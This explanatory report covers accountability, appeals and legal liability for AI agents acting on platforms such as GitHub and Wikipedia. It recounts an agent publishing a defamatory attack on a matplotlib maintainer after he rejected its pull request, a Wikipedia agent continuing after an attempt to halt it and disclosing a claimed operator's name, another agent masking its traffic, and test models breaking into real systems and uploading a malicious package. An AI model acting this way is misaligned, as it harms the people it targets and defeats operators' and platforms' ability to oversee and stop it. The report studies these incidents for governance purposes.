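# Accountability and appeals for AI agents acting on other people's platforms

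## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on someone else's platform?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools that let it run commands, open web pages, send messages and change files. Many agents do this on platforms run by someone other than the agent or the person behind it. A platform is an online service where many parties post, edit or trade. On GitHub, the largest host of software code, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, which holds a project's files and their history. The share covers every pull request that began as an agent's draft, about 110 million in September according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. It therefore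 includes work that people supervised closely and work that developers did in their own repositories.

### One pull request, step by step

Suppose a developer relies on a free library for reading calendar files and notices that it gets some time zones wrong. She tells her agent to find the fault, fix it, and offer the fix to the project. She is the operator, the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it instructions and accounts.

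Her message goes first to an agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, memory and a schedule. OpenClaw, a widely known framework, is a free program that people mostly control through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the framework processes the messages in a session one at a time, because handling two at once could corrupt its state. It then assembles a package of text from a base prompt, a short list of skills, some context files and any overrides for that run. The model has no information about the agent's history or abilities unless the framework includes it in this package. The agent's behavior therefore depends both on the operator's one-line request and on files that she wrote months ago or copied from a stranger.

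The framework sends the package to the model provider, the company that trains and serves the agent's AI model. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the framework runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent has downloaded the code, edited it and run the tests.

The agent needs an account to deliver the fix, since GitHub attributes every action to one. The framework uses the account's stored credentials to open the pull request, which goes to a maintainer, a person (often a volunteer) who decides what enters an open-source project. The maintainer sees an account name, a description and the changed lines, but not the instruction, the context files or the name of the model unless the operator discloses them.

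The maintainer still has to work out whether the change is correct and safe, whether it fits the project, and whether any human takes responsibility for it. This may take an evening, although the operator in the example spent only a minute on her message. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this imbalance "generation-verification asymmetry", meaning that the effort needed to produce a contribution falls faster than the effort needed to check it.

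Opening a pull request is a modest use of write access, here meaning the ability to add or change something on a platform, from a comment to a merged code change. (GitHub uses the term more narrowly, for people to whom a project has given rights over its repository.) Some tools restrict an agent's write access. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents inside a repository's own automation, agents can only read by default, and their writes go through pre-approved operations such as creating a pull request or adding a comment. The service became generally available in November 2026, and its protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). Such limits help a project control the agents its own members run, but not an outsider's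 agent, which runs on the outsider's computer under whatever limits the outsider has set.

### Three ways in

Some agents have their own account, with a username and profile like a person's. The agent that clashed with the maintainers of matplotlib, a plotting library, in February 2026 went by the name crabby-rathbun. GitHub's terms of service, in the version effective since 27 April 2026, require a human to create each account and prohibit bots from registering accounts. But GitHub asks only for a valid email address to open a free personal account, and a real name is optional. Other users therefore cannot be sure whether a person or a program registered such an account, or who the person was.

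Other agents use a registration that the platform designed for software. On GitHub this can be a machine account, which is used only for automated tasks. Its owner, an individual human, sets it up, accepts the terms on its behalf and remains ultimately responsible for what it does, even if several people direct it. An agent's "own" account therefore complies with GitHub's terms only if it is a machine account with a human owner, though the username need not show that it is a machine account. A person may have only one free machine account in addition to a free personal account.

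A platform can also register the agent as an app, a program that users or organisations install with a defined set of permissions. GitHub (2026) introduced agent apps in public preview on 2 June. Once an administrator has installed and enabled one, users can assign it an issue (a logged bug or request), mention it in a comment on a pull request, or give it a prompt. GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* explains that enabling Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex as a coding agent on GitHub also installs an app, whose actions appear in the audit log of the user or organisation that enabled it.

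The remaining route is the user's own account. On GitHub, a user can authorise an app to act in the user's name instead of its own, and GitHub then attributes the action to the user. A comment posted this way shows the user's picture with a small badge for the app, and the logs list the user as the actor but record that the request came through an app. The app can access only what both the user's permissions and its own allow. Personal agents that send email or shop through a person's connected accounts also act with that person's authority. GitHub shows the badge only when the agent uses a registered app. If an agent types into a browser where the user is already logged in, its comment looks like any other comment by that user.

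GitHub's terms deal with part of this confusion by defining a user to include anyone who "directs the use of the Account". An operator who borrows an account somebody else registered still counts as a user, with a user's duties.

### How much of the work a human controls

The account shows whose name is on an action, but not how far a person was involved in it. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, a comparison of AI policies at six open-source organisations, distinguish four modes of contribution:

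- AI-assisted human contribution: a person uses an AI tool as a writing aid and remains responsible.
- AI-generated contribution: an AI system produces the substance, and a person reviews and submits it.
- Semi-autonomous agent contribution: an agent carries out a task of several steps, and a person decides whether to submit the result.
- Autonomous agent contribution: an agent opens issues, pull requests or comments without meaningful human approval of each action.

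The categories overlap. "AI-generated" describes where the content came from, not how independently the agent acted, so most semi-autonomous contributions are also AI-generated. The question of accountability for agents arises in the semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. It is hardest to answer in the autonomous mode, where the maintainer may be the first human to look at the work.

The same agent can make semi-autonomous and autonomous contributions, depending on how each action is approved. If the developer with the calendar problem reads the fix and then approves its submission, her agent's contribution is semi-autonomous. If she lets the agent submit the fix without her review, the contribution is autonomous. Commercial tools let users choose between these modes. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent asks permission before each write action by default and has an autopilot mode for teams that have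 come to trust it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). A maintainer can't tell from the finished pull request which mode was used.

Much also depends on what counts as "meaningful". A person who approves forty permission requests without reading them has not supervised any of the actions. Manita and Amari point to the same difficulty in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not define what separates oversight from rubber-stamping. Their direct evidence of autonomous contributions, up to May 2026, comes mainly from crabby-rathbun's dealings with matplotlib and SymPy, a mathematics library. This evidence shows that autonomous contributions occur, but it is too limited to establish how common they are.

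### Three layers of rules

Three sets of rules apply to the agent's pull request at once, and different people enforce each of them.

The community's rules come from the project. Gao and colleagues distinguish the repository, which is a technical host, from the project, which decides who may contribute and on what conditions. Maintainers can publish these conditions in a contribution guide or a code of conduct, and some projects use them to exclude agents altogether. GitHub lets maintainers enforce the conditions by hiding or deleting comments, locking conversations, blocking accounts from their organisation and temporarily limiting who may interact with the project. These sanctions don't extend to other projects, so an agent blocked by one project can immediately open a pull request at another.

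The platform's terms bind every account on the service, and the platform's staff decide whether someone has broken them. GitHub's staff act on user reports and on problems the company detects itself. They can remove content or make it less visible, hide an account from public view, or suspend the account, which shuts it out of every project.

The law applies regardless of what the project and the platform have agreed to. Courts and regulators decide, and depending on the case they can award damages, order someone to stop, or impose a fine. They work far more slowly than a maintainer who can block an account, and a claimant usually has to name a defendant.

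An action can break the rules of one layer while complying with the others. If a project bans agents, a polite, correct pull request from a properly registered machine account violates the project's rules, but nothing in GitHub's terms forbids it. An account that a bot registered by itself breaches GitHub's terms even if the project welcomes agents. GitHub invites reports about content that violates its own policies, so a maintainer's report about an agent is more likely to succeed if it shows a breach of those policies rather than of the project's rules.

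### Accountability, liability and complaints

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action, can face sanctions for it and has to repair the damage. Legal liability is narrower because it applies only where the law lets a court or an authority hold a party to account, for instance by ordering it to pay. The owner of a machine account is accountable to GitHub, which can suspend the account without going to court. Someone may also be legally liable but never be held accountable because nobody can identify them.

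The agent cannot fill either role. Open-source projects often ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and Manita and Amari note that an agent has no legal standing to give such a warranty, no insurable liability and no way to remedy the harm it causes. After crabby-rathbun's pull request to SymPy, someone warned on the project's mailing list that no human would be held accountable in such a case. That warning can be right even though GitHub's terms make users responsible for their content "and any harm resulting from it", because an email address may be all that anyone knows about a user.

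When something goes wrong, the first step is often to escalate, which means passing the problem to someone with more authority to decide it or stop it. A maintainer escalates by reporting an account to GitHub, and an agent can escalate by stopping and asking its operator. Escalation need not challenge an earlier decision, but an appeal asks for one to be reviewed on the grounds that it was wrong. Reinstatement is the return of access after the user accepts the decision and corrects the violation. GitHub handles appeals and reinstatement requests through one form, but they call for opposite arguments. An operator who believes her agent broke no rule appeals and supplies evidence. If she concedes that it flooded a project with comments, she changes its settings, promises to follow the terms and asks for reinstatement.

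Someone whom an agent has insulted or flooded with worthless pull requests wants the platform to intervene, while an operator whose agent the platform has shut out wants it to reverse that decision. GitHub's procedure covers both complaints. A maintainer can contest GitHub's decision not to act on a report, and an operator can contest a suspension. However, the procedure covers only decisions made by GitHub's own staff. If a maintainer closes the calendar fix without reading it, the developer can only take the matter up with the project.

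The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds a further stage for some of these disputes. It requires online platforms to give reasons for their decisions, handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. GitHub tells users in the EU that they may be able to use such a settlement process if they still think its final decision on an appeal is wrong.

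## What has happened when agents clashed with the people who run a platform?

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used the crabby-rathbun account to offer matplotlib a small speed improvement. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, turned it down, the agent published an attack on him by name. Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is the fullest account. The agent's own public blog and a later anonymous statement from its operator give the other two versions.

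### The matplotlib case, day by day

The task came from an issue Shambaugh had written. He had found a way to speed up some of matplotlib's code, measured the gain and described the fix. Shambaugh says this took him longer than changing the code would have. He left the issue open and labeled it "good first issue" so that a beginner could learn how the project works on an easy task, with help from the maintainers.

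The agent opened pull request 31132 on Tuesday 10 February. The pull request's page and NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* both give that date, while Manita and Amari give 9 February. The later date also fits Shambaugh's finding that the agent was active on GitHub for an unbroken 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, a period that includes the pull request. The change touched three files and, by the agent's own measurement, cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

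Shambaugh closed the pull request on Wednesday 11 February. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, Shambaugh wrote that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib also required a human who understood the change to stand behind any new code. The maintainers later discussed the change itself and decided they would not have merged it anyway, because the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine.

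Eight hours into its 59-hour stretch, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions, found a 25% speedup that the project had accepted, and presented it as proof of hypocrisy. It wrote that he was insecure, felt threatened by AI, and was protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and stated invented details as fact.

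The agent described the same events in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). Its next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response and considering an appeal to matplotlib's maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued. The agent had therefore attacked Shambaugh publicly before trying to appeal, although it could have commented on the closed pull request to ask another maintainer for a second look.

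After people had argued about the attack in the thread, the agent published an apology, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It wrote that it had crossed a line, and that it would read project guidelines more carefully and comment only on the work, not the people. Mossdorf dates the apology to a day after the attack, though the apology's web address contains the date 11 February. The attack post was still online when Mossdorf's report appeared. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps a copy of the apology, has a list of "key points" that describes it as advice on using matplotlib's programming interface and doesn't mention the attack.

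Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online about the attack sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that AI had fabricated. The site admitted this and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh points out that readers knew whom to hold responsible at Ars Technica, which had a reputation to protect, whereas nobody could put the same pressure on the agent's unidentified operator.

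### The same agent at SymPy and elsewhere

The agent kept working after the apology. On the afternoon of 12 February it published a status report, Rathbun's *Morning Later* (2026), which listed open pull requests at seven projects, most of them scientific. The maintainers' responses varied widely. At AiiDA, a maintainer had closed one pull request because it duplicated another, but had offered credit as a co-author. At PySCF, a chemistry library, someone had warned that an OpenClaw agent was behind the account and suggested blocking it.

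The agent had opened pull request 29145 at SymPy on 11 or 12 February (Manita and Amari give both dates). By the agent's account, SymPy's maintainers first asked for ordinary paperwork: release notes, and a name and email address for the file listing contributors. Other contributors then recognised the account from the matplotlib dispute and raised it on the mailing list. They found that SymPy's AI policy, only weeks old, assumed a human was operating the tool. Jassem Manita, who co-wrote the policy comparison, also took part in these events by proposing an amendment to the policy on 13 February. SymPy closed the proposal without merging it on 9 March, and the related issue was still open on 7 May.

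*Morning Later* also contains evidence of how the agent and its operator divided decisions. The agent addressed the operator as "you" and said it was waiting for a decision on the name for SymPy's records and an answer about PySCF, where it had raised the possibility of closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account. If the operator's later account is true, the agent asked about a contributor's email address but not about publishing an attack on a named person.

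### What the operator said

In his first post, Shambaugh had asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. The operator came forward anonymously around 17 February, six days after the attack, and Shambaugh reproduced much of the statement in the last post of his series. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which left each provider with only part of the evidence it would have needed to notice a problem.

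The operator gave the agent broad instructions to find bugs in scientific open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, look for new repositories and respond to issues, and to keep a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually told it to respond itself and not ask.

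The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. (As written, one sentence of the denial means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.) The operator says that after the agent reported the negative reaction, their only reply was that it should "act more professional". The agent described the guidance somewhat differently in a GitHub comment, writing that the operator had told it to work out issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on arguing. In both versions, the guidance came after the attack.

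The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six days. The operator had asked for a blog to follow the agent's work, and the attack appeared on that blog. The agent had also reported the complaints directly to the operator. The operator may not have known about the post in time to prevent it, but that cannot explain why the agent ran for all six days.

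Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. By the time he published the operator's statement, the account was no longer active on GitHub.

### The personality file

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a context file called SOUL.md. The operator published this agent's version. It opened with the statement that the agent was important and "a scientific programming God", followed by instructions to have strong opinions, look for answers before asking for help, call things out, and champion free speech. A section headed "Don't stand down" contained instructions to push back and not let humans or other AI systems intimidate the agent.

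The file's only rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Everything else was "fair game". The file ended with an invitation for the agent to revise it as it learned who it was, and an instruction to tell the user about any change.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, and he found none in the file. It also contained no instruction to harm anyone, and its one rule arguably prohibited what the agent did. But it had nothing more specific about how to respond when a maintainer said no. It included several lines about standing firm but none about accepting a project's decision or checking with the operator before writing about a person.

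### How autonomous was the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote the post by hand or prompted a chatbot for it.

The case for a human impostor rests mostly on background facts. No attack of this type had happened before, and people do pretend to be agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He notes that this estimate might include people prompting real agents.

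Several observations suggest otherwise. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It researched and published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts had the usual marks of AI writing, such as heavy use of bold type and lists, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and rambled more. The operator's statement also used curly apostrophes, as a word processor makes them, while the agent's posts used straight ones.

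This is good evidence that software wrote the attack, but it does little to settle whether someone asked for it. The operator could have sent the agent a short message at any point in those 59 hours. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but added that it is also trivial to prompt an agent to do it while keeping full control of its actions.

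Shambaugh bases his view that nobody asked the agent to do what it did partly on the operator's denial and partly on the agent's comment that it received guidance only afterwards. He gives that comment little weight, and in it the agent is also confused about who deployed it. He also notes that the personality file in the operator's statement matches the one the agent published, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could edit the blog where both files appeared, so the match is weak confirmation.

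The agent's later behaviour is somewhat better evidence. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to provoke people. The attack post stayed up after the apology, which suggests no one was managing the blog closely. There was also little reason beforehand to expect the post to attract so much attention.

But the operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including the file. They waited six days to come forward, and they may have wanted attention or entertainment. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story going viral. If that was the operator, they would have had a financial motive, though Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists are more likely. With the operator's message logs, he could answer most of these questions, but he had only the agent's public activity on GitHub. His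 75% is a reasoned estimate by the person the agent attacked.

Within the 75%, Shambaugh sees two ways the agent could have become combative. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, as suggested by human-looking mistakes in lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" Or the agent may have rewritten the file bit by bit. The operator said they did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of both. If the agent did add those lines, the file allowed it to, and the operator had not kept track of the changes.

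Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less than people think, because targeted harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace whether or not a person ordered it. That is right about the effect on the victim, but the agent's autonomy matters more for judging the operator, since ordering an attack is a different kind of wrong from failing to supervise an agent. The legal consequences may differ too.

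### TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind on Wikipedia

A month later, an agent on Wikipedia ended up in a dispute with the site's volunteer editors even though it had disclosed that it was an agent. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes the case. An account called TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. One, about the Long Bets project, was competent enough to pass a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the writing as AI-generated.

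The agent soon replied that it was built with Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw. Without being asked, it added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking the accuracy and sourcing of everything it added. The articles still broke Wikipedia's rules, which prohibit using AI to generate new articles from scratch. An editor blocked the account. Wikipedia also has an approval process for bots, but the dispute was about the new articles and the agent's conduct.

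Blocked users can normally still edit their own talk page, the discussion page attached to an account. Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked on the agent's talk page what the agent was for. The agent answered at length the next day and gave the full name of its alleged operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and editors could not tell whether the name was correct or whether any human had chosen to disclose it.

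Editors also tried twice to halt the underlying model directly. According to The Wikipedian, the agent fell silent after the first attempt, just before the block, but the second attempt, made after the agent had named its alleged operator, failed. The agent then posted a section on its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the heading. It accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and of harassment for interfering with its part in the discussion. It also argued that asking who its operator was amounted to attacking a private person, although it had supplied a name itself. The block prevented it from filing a formal complaint on the noticeboard where administrators handle disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page too.

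TomWikiAssist then wrote a blog post called "The Interrogation", in which it accepted that the block was fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile. The post didn't mention the complaint the agent had filed. The agent also described the incident on Moltbook, where another agent offered sympathetic advice. Unlike the matplotlib agent, TomWikiAssist tried the platform's own channels before publishing its grievance, and it accepted the main decision against it.

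The evidence about the operator's role is limited. The editor the agent had accused examined the history of its public code and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts to halt the model. If so, somebody was watching the dispute and helped the agent continue. The Wikipedian wrote to a person it believed to be the operator but had received no reply by the time of publication. Some editors suspected that the agent was a hoax by a human. One replied that this made no practical difference, because Wikipedia would respond the same way to a person pretending to be an agent.

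On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and used connections that made its traffic look as if it came from ordinary homes. It never said it was an agent. After the report, the account stopped editing without arguing, and editors blocked it. The case caused far less discussion than TomWikiAssist, but editors also had less information, because the account never stated its purpose, named its operator or explained how the edits came about.

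### Cases with a known operator

In some disputes the people responsible were easy to find. In December 2025, Willison recalls, AI Village, a public project in which several agents work together, sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited messages as "acts of kindness". He thought these wasted the recipients' time but were much less serious than an attempt to coerce a maintainer by damaging his reputation.

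SymPy had another case in March 2026. The researcher Fu Yiwen wrote to the project's mailing list to apologise for opening issues while experimenting with tools that detect faults automatically (*Intent and transparency about my research on automated regression testing*, 2026). Fu admitted not explaining the research first and promised to follow the community's rules. The SymPy maintainer Oscar Benjamin thanked Fu for coming forward but replied that an email was not enough. Having an identifiable operator did not settle the matter, but it gave Benjamin someone who could answer for the issues and whom he could ask to do more.

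In *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a discussion on the Python language's forum, a SymPy contributor reported that a company was running bots on a public copy of SymPy, apparently to test whether AI could replace the project's contributors. The bots tagged real contributors as they worked. The company was known, but readers could not tell whether a person had written any given comment, because one account seemed to post both bot-written and human-written comments. The contributor objected that it should always be possible to tell the two apart.

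The most serious incidents on record were break-ins rather than disputes over rules. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

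Responsibility was easier to establish in these tests than in a dispute over a pull request, although the potential for harm was much greater. Anthropic was both the model provider and the operator, and it published the findings under its own name, so nobody had to infer who was in charge from punctuation or posting times. The organisations affected knew whom to contact, and Anthropic had records of what its models had done. However, the company was also assessing its own conduct, which is a weakness of this arrangement.

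### Comparing the cases

An account can disclose that it belongs to an agent without disclosing who operates it. The matplotlib agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent from the start, so Shambaugh could apply his project's policy within a day. He still had no one to hold to account, and even the operator's statement did not give a name. TomWikiAssist named an operator, but editors could not rely on the name. HermeneuticMind disclosed neither that it was an agent nor who operated it. A person or organisation was openly responsible for the system only in cases such as Fu's and Anthropic's.

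A second difference is who could stop the agent. Shambaugh could close a pull request, and Wikipedia's editors could block an account, but neither step shut down the agent. The matplotlib agent moved on to other projects and TomWikiAssist to other sites. In Shambaugh's view, no central party could have switched off such an agent, because OpenClaw agents run on people's own computers using a mix of commercial and open models. GitHub could have suspended the account and a model provider could have cut off service, but the operator had several providers to choose from, so only the operator could reliably stop the agent.

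People who had not caused the damage did most of the work of repairing it. Shambaugh spent hours on the first day writing a reply, and he said he was unusually well prepared because he knew how OpenClaw worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. On Wikipedia, volunteers reviewed the articles and investigated the account. Manita and Amari report that people had to clean up after crabby-rathbun by hand in several repositories. The agent published an apology but, at least at first, left the attack online. The operator also apologised, but Shambaugh did not report any offer to repair the harm.

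Recourse was uneven on both sides. The matplotlib agent or its operator could have asked other maintainers to review the closure. TomWikiAssist had a talk page until Wikipedia withdrew it. Shambaugh could ask GitHub to act on the account, but he chose to have it preserved as evidence, and his most effective remedy was his own blog. Someone without his time, knowledge or readers would have found it much harder to answer the attack. A victim who wants more than a correction would normally need to identify the operator first.

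These cases give almost no indication of how often such clashes happen. They became known because two agents wrote about themselves at length, a maintainer investigated what had happened to him, and a company chose to publish its test failures. An agent that edits carefully under a human-sounding name, or an operator who quietly deletes an offensive post, would leave no comparable record. There is also no useful total to compare the known cases with. SecurityScorecard, a security company, counted more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet in February 2026, according to Manita and Amari, but that figure measures a security weakness and includes agents that never touched anyone else's project. The cases do show that an agent can turn a routine refusal into a public dispute, and that its operator can stay out of reach while other people deal with the consequences.

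## Who is responsible for what an agent does?

If the statement from the matplotlib agent's operator is true, nobody ordered the attack on Shambaugh or read it before the agent published it. Several parties still made it possible: the operator, the companies that provided the models, the developers of OpenClaw, and the platforms that hosted the agent's account and blog. A platform's terms of service partly settle who is responsible for such an act, but an injured person has to rely mainly on the general law.

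### What an account owner promises GitHub

Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, the owner of a machine account and anyone else who directs an account are responsible to GitHub for activity on that account, even when an agent carries it out. A court is less certain to enforce these duties against an operator whose agent registered the account by itself, because a contract normally requires agreement and the operator may never have seen the sign-up page.

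Under its terms, GitHub can suspend an account at any time, with or without a reason. Users also promise to indemnify GitHub, so if a maintainer sued the company over an agent's comment, GitHub could pass the cost on to the operator. Users of GitHub's own AI features, such as Copilot, accept responsibility for reviewing, testing and validating the output before they use it, so an operator who lets Copilot's work go out unread has little basis for blaming GitHub for the result.

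None of this compensates the maintainer. The operator makes these promises to GitHub, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, unless they meant to give someone else that right. GitHub's terms do not give injured users a claim for damages against other users. A maintainer with a GitHub account has also agreed to release the company from all claims connected with a dispute with another user.

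A maintainer might still use the operator's acceptance of the terms as evidence that the operator knew who was responsible for supervising the account. But to get compensation or a court order, the maintainer needs tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which applies between people who have no contract with each other.

### Why the law treats an agent as an instrument

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, excludes software from this role and describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties, and a program can do neither. It also cannot agree to the relationship and has no money of its own to pay damages.

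This position has critics. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents* (Notre Dame Law Review), points out that the Restatement limits its statement to the present and cites only one article in support. Some scholars think agency law could cover software, since it already deals with human agents who use discretion or ignore their instructions. Others think this would only add new ambiguities. Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas rather than applying it directly to AI.

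Treating the agent as an instrument stops an operator from blaming it as a separate culprit, but doesn't make the operator liable for everything the agent does. People whose tools injure someone generally have to pay only if they meant to cause harm or were careless. But an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every precaution. A victim could therefore be worse off because the operator used software instead of hiring someone. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, argue that replacing a person with software shouldn't reduce anyone's duty of care.

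Applying the employer's rule to AI agents causes two problems. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, also quoted by Kolt, warns that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Courts also ask whether an employee acted within the scope of the job, looking at factors such as drunkenness or a private grudge. These questions make little sense for software. Inyoung Cheong and co-authors conclude in *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law and AI, that it is more natural to treat everything the system does as within scope and hold the company that provides it fully responsible.

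Their main warning is that users who hear the word "agent" may assume that the software owes them loyalty, as a lawyer or an estate agent does, and that it will bear responsibility for its mistakes. But the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user all influence its behaviour, so it cannot be loyal to the user alone. The provider's terms of service may also cap its liability or require arbitration. A user who relies on the analogy could delegate too much and discover only after something goes wrong that no one has accepted the duties of a human agent.

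### Negligence and defamation when the operator read nothing

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The state legislature summarised this rule when it considered a bill on AI. An operator who neither ordered nor read a post may still have been careless when setting up the agent or deciding how closely to watch it.

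The Restatement similarly makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling human agents, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. In the matplotlib case, a claimant could point to the instruction to answer comments without asking, the freedom to publish, the personality file's lines about not backing down, and the six days the agent kept running.

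The operator's best defence would be that the harm was not foreseeable, since negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm. In February 2026 this argument was reasonable because no earlier attack of this kind was known. The publicity around that case makes it much weaker for anyone who starts a similar agent now. The argument also depends on how a court describes the harm. Few people would have predicted an essay about hypocrisy over a 25% speedup, but it was easier to predict that an agent told to be combative, and able to publish blog posts without review, might publish something false about a person. Kolt doubts that the foreseeability requirement suits AI agents at all, since their behaviour is so hard to predict.

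In negligence cases, courts are also more willing to compensate damage to a person's body or property than a loss of income or reputation alone, so the victim of a false post would normally sue for defamation instead.

In the United States, a claimant in a defamation case generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, communication to at least one other person, some degree of fault, and harm. An insult such as "insecure" is usually opinion, but an invented detail presented as fact can count as a false statement of fact. Negligent communication is enough, so an operator can be responsible for publishing a post without posting it themselves.

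The operator's failure to read the post could help or hurt them, depending on who the victim is. If the victim is a private person, negligence about the truth is usually enough, and letting a program publish unchecked claims about people looks negligent. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never saw the post can hardly have known it was false, and a failure to check does not normally meet the standard. A well-known maintainer might count as a public figure in a public dispute about a project. English law is less favourable to the operator. The claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, but the defendant has to prove that the statement was true.

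The operator's position gets worse once someone reports the post. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people can be liable for the continued publication of defamatory material if they know it is on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. It is less settled how far this rule extends to blogs. Still, an operator who has read a complaint can no longer claim not to know about the post, and taking it down requires little effort.

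### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal considered Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022. It replied that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

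In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He decided that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

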